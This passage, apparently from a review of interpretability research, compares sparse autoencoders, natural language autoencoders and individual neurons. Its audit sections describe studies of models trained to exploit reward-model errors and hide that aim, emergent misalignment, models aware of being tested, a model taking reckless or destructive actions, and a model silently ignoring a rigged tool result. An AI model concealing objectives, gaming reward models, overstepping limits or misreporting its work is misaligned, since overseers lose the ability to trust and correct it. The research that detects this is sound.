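One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected to choosing research by its expected practical benefits, arguing that scientists such as Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. The team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought that too many already did.

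Later that month, the team released a much larger collection of sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, more than five times Nanda's figure for the original Gemma Scope.

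In the announcement, the team repeated that basic research on such tools remained a lower priority, but said it hoped others would find them useful. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work using sparse autoencoders to study how models behave. To address several problems discussed in the March post, the team trained the new autoencoders with a penalty on frequent latents and a version of the Matryoshka loss, and made separate ones for the chat models.

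Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction, though for different reasons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially from trying to break models down into understandable components to work that should help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey cites a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by AI systems and the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking.

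Some researchers have also tried to discover what activations contain without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. People can read the descriptions directly instead of working out what each latent means. But as with sparse autoencoders, the training objective is accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true.

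## Reports of use in auditing, debugging and science

Most of the comparisons that sparse autoencoders lost began with an already named concept. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains the poor results. In detection and steering, a person picks a concept, such as "harmful request", and the method has to find or produce it. In discovery, the concept is unknown until the method finds it. In their review, the negative results came from tasks that act on known concepts, while the positive ones came from papers looking for unknown concepts. They suggest using latents to find, for example, unsuspected concepts that bias a model's outputs or predict people's health.

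But there are simple baselines for discovery too, such as searching the training data or reading the model's outputs. Even a linear probe might have revealed the question marks that a latent found in Google DeepMind's data.

Most evidence on discovery comes from case reports, and people tend to report successes. Suppose 200 teams each use a dictionary to investigate a puzzling behaviour, and it helps 5% of them. If only those ten teams publish, the literature contains ten successes, just as it would if 20 teams had tried and half had succeeded. One confirmed case shows that a discovery is possible, but not how often the method works. It also can't show whether the team needed a dictionary unless somebody tried an easier method too.

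### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Because the researchers already knew the objective, they could more easily judge what the teams found.

The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's responses during training in place of human judges. The researchers generated documents about 52 invented errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. It also began exploiting the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it to hide this aim.

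Three teams received the model's weights and training data. The data included 4.5 million text sequences, of which about 450 were the invented documents. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and sparse autoencoders | A latent | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data and sparse autoencoders | Latents, and prompts that began the model's reply for it | 31 |
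| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prompts that began the model's reply for it, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the latents that fired most strongly at the final full stop. After checking almost 200, the researcher found one that fired on the invented documents.

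The figure of 1.5 hours is flattering, however, because it is the time of the fastest person in a larger group. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team, which the organisers split after a member working from New York solved the puzzle before most of the others in California had woken up. The rest of the group needed three times as many researcher-hours as the team without sparse autoencoders, though the teams also differed in size and background.

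Marks and colleagues later tried a simpler method, using the same sentence as a search query and ranking the training documents by similarity of meaning with a small open model. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search does not use the audited model, so its success weakens the evidence that Team 1's latent had revealed something hidden inside Claude. The latent may just have responded to text about the behaviour of AI systems.

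Latents did succeed in some places where the search failed. Searching with a transcript in which Claude adds chocolate to a recipe usually didn't lead to the documents, but latents about reward-model errors fired on such transcripts. They also fired on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Across 100 ordinary chats, 83 of the dictionary's million latents were active on more than 90% of these markers, and two of the 83 concerned reward-model errors. An auditor could read 83 latents quickly, but the researchers already knew the answer and thought of checking the marker only after noticing one of these latents there. They concluded that interpretability can help with audits in principle, and that more blind tests were needed to know whether it does in practice.

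### Persona latents and broad misbehaviour

OpenAI used latents to investigate the unknown cause of emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance.

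Researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer and ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after harmful training. They took the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the resulting misbehaviour.

The strongest latent fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down in the retrained models suppressed such answers. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Several of the other nine latents involve sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. These results suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad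 advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of their behaviour.

The change in the toxic persona latent also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study, though this is less impressive because the researchers had ranked the latents using nine of the misaligned models. When good and bad training data were mixed, misbehaviour appeared once 75% of the examples were bad for insecure code, and 25% for health advice. The latent's activity rose substantially at only 5% bad data, when the misalignment test still gave a score of zero. The latent could therefore be a useful early warning of bad data, but this result doesn't show that the models trained on 5% bad data would have misbehaved in some way the test missed.

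Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with sparse autoencoders than with simpler ways of finding directions, but they didn't run a controlled comparison. They also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by rewarding bad answers. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, so someone could have arrived at the persona explanation more easily by reading it. GPT-4o writes no such reasoning, so latents were more useful there. Further training on a few hundred correct examples removed most of the misbehaviour without using latents.

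The researchers admit that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew about the behaviour, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing two models that differed only by brief, narrow training.

Other work gives the finding some support. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), a separate group reports latents that became more active in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* links several of the latents whose activation fell most after the harmful training to a helpful assistant persona and to better behaviour.

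### Debugging unwanted completions

The latents that change most during training don't necessarily cause the unwanted behaviour, and developers often have no "before" model to compare. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method that needs only one model. They sample answers to the same prompt until they have a good one and a bad one. Then they use slopes, as in sparse feature circuits, to estimate how much each latent's direction contributed to each answer:

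contribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the latent's decoder direction. The slope g measures how the loss on that answer changes with the activation. If a is 3 further along d than ā and g · d is −0.2, the contribution is 0.6, which is roughly how much the loss would rise if the activation were moved back to average along d. A latent matters for the behaviour if it contributes much more to the bad answers than to the good ones. The formula leaves out the encoder, so a latent can rank highly without firing, and the dictionary is in effect a list of about two million candidate directions.

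Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this method to 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health advice, and to 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first in both cases. It activates on long, emotional political arguments. Steering other, well-behaved models with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

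Someone debugging a model that flatters its users probably would not have labelled examples of heated political writing, so this latent is a good example of an unexpected hypothesis. The steering results are weaker evidence that the latent explains the original behaviour, because turning it up makes a model write incendiary text, which a judge would probably mark as misaligned whatever had gone wrong in the first model. The comparisons were with random latents and with latents chosen by the earlier method. A direction calculated from the difference between the good and bad answers would have been a more demanding comparison.

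### Latents in system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes a section on "white-box" analysis, the study of a model's internals. According to the online summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model and estimated which latents affected the model's behaviour. The latents' labels included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

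Anthropic also used latents to monitor the model's training. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that regularly sampled training transcripts and used latents for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested. Anthropic repeated the approach for Claude Opus 4.7, according to that model's card.

Developers care about test awareness because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested but had not said so, then suppressed them to see whether its behaviour changed.

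Monitoring of this kind starts from a list of known concepts, and Peng and colleagues concede that latents may be weaker for such tasks. In Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, latents did not beat a simple alternative, a direction calculated from one pair of contrasting prompts.

Later cards still rely on internal evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. In the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the evidence connects test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports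 that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

"Interpretability tools" could mean latents, descriptions in words or both, so the 43% can't be credited to sparse autoencoders in particular. cheema also objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

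### Proteins and genomes

Biologists have already annotated many proteins and genomes, which allows an independent check on what latents represent. In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as strings of amino acids. They compared where each latent fires with known features such as binding sites. Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched known concepts, covering as many as 143 concepts, compared with at most 46 of the model's neurons per layer, covering 15.

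A dictionary has many more latents than a layer has neurons, so it has more chances to match a concept. For annotated concepts, a supervised probe would also be a stronger baseline than single neurons. Latents are more promising where annotations are missing, and Simon and Zou used them to suggest additions to protein databases.

In 2025, the creators of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, found a latent that fires on prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. It also fires on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep from past infections. Biologists already knew the two are related, so this confirms the latent's meaning but is not a new finding about bacteria.

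### Descriptions in words

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe activations in words, which people read instead of latents. They use two copies of the model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's usual vector and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

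This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into gibberish while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The writing got worse but stayed readable.

Researchers used the method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

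In another test, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the mismatch. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph built from latents supported this, with a latent for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". Here the latents were useful for checking a hypothesis that had come from elsewhere.

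The descriptions also suggested test awareness that Claude did not express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions treated the situation as a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a rate of 26% on a set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations. The rate rose when the researchers steered Claude toward test awareness and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. The rate is useful for comparing situations, but it isn't the probability that Claude believes it is being tested.

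Many of the descriptions contain false details. For a passage on Korean history, one named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. But those checks only cover claims about the text, which people can read. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could also produce a plausible but false account of Claude's reasoning, and nobody has a direct way to check that. A latent is a much simpler calculation and has less capacity to produce false accounts, although people can still mislabel it.

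Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI agent audit the model with the hidden objective again, using different tools. Earlier agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. This time, the sparse autoencoder and the natural language autoencoder were trained only on general text. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the objective even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setting. They had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model errors that connected those habits.

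The comparison favours natural language autoencoders in one respect, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the audited model and its weights already contain what that model learned from the invented documents. This advantage is legitimate, since an auditor could do the same with a real model. The result also depended on the layer. When agents could search only the corpus containing the invented documents, they again did well without any interpretability tool, and natural language autoencoders gave no further benefit.

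Another reason to keep using latents is that they take less compute than natural language descriptions. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so using one to check every token during a large training run is impractical. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes use little enough compute that they might make this practical. Anthropic is still developing sparse autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation.

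All these audit comparisons involve one planted objective in one model. AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader test. It is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, that direct questions don't reveal. Researchers can give an auditing agent different tools and measure its success rate with each.

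## Whether networks are made of sparse, straight-line features

Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few features, each with one fixed direction. Researchers have found features that need more than one direction, and a dictionary of single directions can represent these only in pieces. Others, mostly in 2026, have argued that a network's own neurons are interpretable enough to study without a learned dictionary. If either claim held for most of what a model represents, training autoencoders better wouldn't resolve the objection.

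### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, and those for the months lie around another. When the researchers moved an activation to another day's place on the circle, the model's answer tended to change to match.

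A circle suits this kind of arithmetic. Each day is about 51 degrees from the next, so adding two days means turning about 103 degrees from any starting day, and one step past Sunday returns to Monday. A single direction could only store the day as a position on a line, with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends.

You could try to describe the circle as two ordinary features, one for each axis of its plane. Engels and colleagues explain why this fails. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. The axes of a circle do neither, because a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0, while at most points both are nonzero. The simple model of an activation therefore needs an extra term for the day:

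x = (u cos θ + v sin θ) + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

Here u and v are perpendicular directions and θ is the day's angle on the circle. The terms are still added together, so the circle contradicts only the idea that every feature has a single direction.

### How a dictionary cuts up a circle

Four latents pointing along u, −u, v and −v can rebuild any point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at once. But training rewards sparsity, so it may prefer to cover the circle with many latents and use only the nearest one. For a circle of radius one with evenly spaced latents, the average squared errors are:

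| Latents on the circle | Active at once | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Up to 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0003 |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter but never to zero, so a dictionary can always reduce its error slightly by using more latents on the same circle. Eric Michaud and colleagues warned in 2025 that a dictionary could in theory use up its latents on a few common curved features and miss many rare ones, but they left open whether real dictionaries do this.

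If only the seven days occur, seven latents reconstruct them perfectly, and each would get an accurate label such as "Monday". The order of the days appears only in the angles between the latents' directions, not in the labels. Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and days three apart have one of −0.90. Someone who reads the latents one at a time won't learn how the model adds two days to Monday, but examining them together can help. Engels and colleagues found circles by grouping latents with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructed.

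Models can represent numbers in a more complicated shape than a straight line. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, 2025) reported that three mid-sized models represent a whole number as a helix. Part of the representation grows in a straight line with the number, while other parts move around circles, completing a turn each time the number increases by 2, 5, 10 or 100, depending on the circle.

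Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported another curve that year in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. To predict where a line of fixed-width text will break, Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters the line already contains. It represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Each latent fires over a limited range of counts, and the ranges overlap. The latents described the count accurately, but the researchers found the later steps of the computation easier to explain in terms of the whole curve.

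These examples all involve quantities with a natural order or cycle, where researchers would think to look for curves. A feature for a particular bridge has no obvious reason to curve. Nobody knows what share of a model's features are curved like those for the days of the week.

### What the reconstruction error contains

If a dictionary's only flaw were missing features, its error would be easy to predict from the activation. When the dictionary has no latent for a feature f with strength a, the error contains a·f, and a weighted sum of the activation's entries can estimate a. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark tested this in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A linear map from the activation predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length.

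The unpredictable half seems to be a different kind of error. It contained fewer features that a dictionary could still learn, so a larger dictionary may not remove it. Curved features could cause some of it. When several latents each cover part of a circle, the error jumps wherever one latent replaces another, and no weighted sum can reproduce those jumps. Encoder mistakes could also contribute.

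The error also changes the network's predictions more than its size suggests. Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing GPT-2's activations with their reconstructions typically changed its predictions two to four times as much as adding a random error of the same size. The autoencoder's errors evidently fall more in directions that later layers use, whereas random errors fall mostly in directions those layers barely use.

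Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a good autoencoder at one layer usually leaves a model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit can require insertions at several layers, which may worsen the predictions further. Bushnaq also pointed out that a dictionary might capture only half or even a tenth of a model's features and still raise the prediction loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

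### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons have no reconstruction error, because they are part of the network. Critics usually object that neurons are too hard to interpret and that describing the model takes too many of them. Marks and colleagues seemed to confirm the second objection when they found that circuits for subject-verb agreement needed far more neurons than latents.

Arora and colleagues found that this comparison had put neurons at a disadvantage. Earlier work had counted the entries of the MLP's output, after the second matrix mixes the neurons. These entries are no more likely to have a meaning than the individual numbers in the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, before the mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

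They also improved the estimate of how much each neuron matters. The averaged slopes that Marks and colleagues used can be noisy in deep models. Their method, RelP, treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed at their values on the current prompt, so it needs only one backward pass. They still tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons. Holding everything outside a circuit of roughly 200 neurons at its average value preserved nearly all of the model's performance, and holding the circuit itself at its average destroyed nearly all of it. Sparse autoencoders needed circuits of about the same size, even though those circuits could include reconstruction errors as components.

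This is the clearest direct comparison between neurons and latents, but its main task is simple grammar. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and found small sets of neurons for the separate steps. A small circuit means that few neurons matter for a task, but some of those neurons may still lack a clear meaning.

### What a pole is

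Many current language models use a neuron with two weighted sums, called the gate and the up value:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU, so a strongly negative gate nearly shuts the neuron off. With a gate of 3, an up value of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an up value of −2 gives about −5.7. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so it can push the stream in either of two opposite directions.

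The positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation are called its poles, and the two can respond to different things. The ReLU neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model have only a positive pole.

### Rereading the evidence for superposition

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons are polysemantic. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread that evidence.

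One piece of evidence came from a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the required structure. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports Cammarata's view that the well-known neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape common to both.

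Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design. With the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. This is good evidence that poor design was much of the reason InceptionV1's neurons were hard to interpret, though it is weaker evidence about language models.

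Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one feature during training and later comes to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, the network could have grouped almost any features that rarely interfere, so the grouping carries little information, whereas under Cammarata's account each step in the neuron's history makes sense. Following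 neurons through training can therefore help distinguish the two explanations, even if the finished neuron looks equally odd under both.

That difference matters more for theory than for someone inspecting a finished model, who would still need to know that "iy" and "do it yourself" activate the same neuron. Counting poles also makes the headline figure easier to reach, because a neuron with two unrelated functions, one for each sign, can count as two clean poles.

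### Goodfire's larger study

The essay was informal, and its numbers came from preliminary audits. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed it with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). The model is a mixture of experts, so each layer has many small MLPs and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero, the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were polysemantic, but with few enough modes to list. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for "tornado".

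AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Remove the neuron, then restore activations predicted from the description | Recovers 73% of the damage that could be restored, for strong activations |
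| Write new text designed to activate the neuron | Activates it more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The 95% is limited evidence because random text contains few near misses, so a label that is too broad could pass, as "the word stop" can for a latent. The restoration test is harder to pass because the predictions must be good enough to repair the model's output, but it covers only strong activations.

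Tigges and colleagues also analyzed the modes of random directions as a baseline. This control matters because Bolukbasi and colleagues found misleading patterns in random directions of BERT as well as in its neurons. If random mixtures of neurons had equally tidy modes, there would be no reason to prefer the neurons themselves.

### Judging neurons by what they add

A neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still have the same effect on the output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, in which one neuron promotes the word "John" both when the prompt concerns the password cracker John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

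Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which uses average slopes to translate a direction inside the model into the concepts it represents. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

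The 1% figure measures something different from the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, so the two don't contradict each other. The figure also depends on the J-lens. In October, Anthropic described an improved version of the J-lens, partly because very noisy slopes at some token positions had corrupted the average in the original.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, using automated descriptions, J-lens readings and the passages that activated each neuron most. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but less well than classifiers trained on labels. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

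Latents also tended to do worse than supervised probes at detection. The steering result looks better than the latents' scores in AxBench, but the tests differ, so it doesn't show that neurons are better for steering. Neurons do have the advantage of not requiring a trained dictionary. Researchers can also compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model directly with the same neuron in the original.

### Which activations and neurons to count

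Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on how far down the range of activations you look. One neuron's strongest activations concern the Titanic, while its weaker ones concern voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the time. For strong activations alone, Cammarata puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, based on fairly small samples. Counting weak activations and using a stricter standard for what makes two things related would give a lower number.

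The study by Tigges and colleagues offers a way to choose the threshold by measuring how much worse the model performs without the weak activations. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the study's sparsity figures come from one unusual model. Some of this model's neurons belong to a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left those untouched. Including them raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

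inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is roughly 4,600 per layer, compared with tens or hundreds of latents in a typical dictionary. The dictionary's shorter list usually comes with a much larger loss of accuracy, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, nobody could read 286,000 neurons for every token. A short circuit for one task is a more realistic way to use them.

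The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert neuron receives only tokens that the router has already sorted. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. inneratom-ai has not yet tested this in Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

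### Other texts and other critics

Labels for neurons can also fail on new kinds of text, as the BERT study showed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants Goodfire's methods tested on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, but a description that works on familiar text may not help then. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

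Several prominent researchers considered the October essay less significant than its enthusiasts did. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Nanda called the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he objected to its loose use of the word "readable". Cammarata agrees that some people have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

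Leo Gao, lead author on the GPT-4 dictionary study, proposed a stricter standard in a 2024 reply to Bushnaq: an explanation should be both necessary and sufficient for a latent to fire, which amounts to high recall and high precision. This would also be a good test for neurons. "Titanic" could describe a neuron's strongest activations very well and still fail to account for the steam engines.

Other recent work still treats mixed neurons as common. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes many neurons as polysemantic and attributes vague labels to giving each neuron only one description. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate the parts of a neuron using only its weights. They compare the weights with every token in the vocabulary and look for rotations that match a few tokens very strongly, a pattern they found to be typical of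 neurons with a single coherent concept. In vision, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components explained AlexNet better than neurons did. However, AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so it also lacks the design improvements that Cammarata credits.

### If superposition proved rare

Even if individual neurons were readable, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemantic neurons and superposition are different phenomena. The 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If even a tenth of them had distinct functions, their output directions would have to overlap. Readable neurons would therefore make superposition more likely in the residual stream, which many of the best-known dictionaries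 describe.

Dictionaries trained on MLP neurons would largely lose their main reason for having more latents than neurons. The large gap in readability that Bricken and colleagues measured would still hold for their one-layer model, but nobody could assume it for modern models without repeating the comparison with better tools for reading neurons. Feature shrinking would matter less, because Cui and colleagues derived it from features that share dimensions. The poor recovery that Korznikov and colleagues found with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions would also matter less.

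Other flaws don't depend on superposition. Absorption, hedging and the distortion from too low an L0 appeared in toy data where every feature had its own dimension. These errors come from the training objective and from features that occur together, so they would remain even in a network with enough dimensions for every feature. A dictionary would still split a circular feature into several latents in such a network.

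The practical results would still hold too, whatever explains them. The Golden Gate Bridge latent would still steer Claude, and supervised probes would still detect harmful requests better than a handful of latents. But anyone claiming that a dictionary of MLP activations was worth training would have to show that it outperformed the neurons it was trained on.
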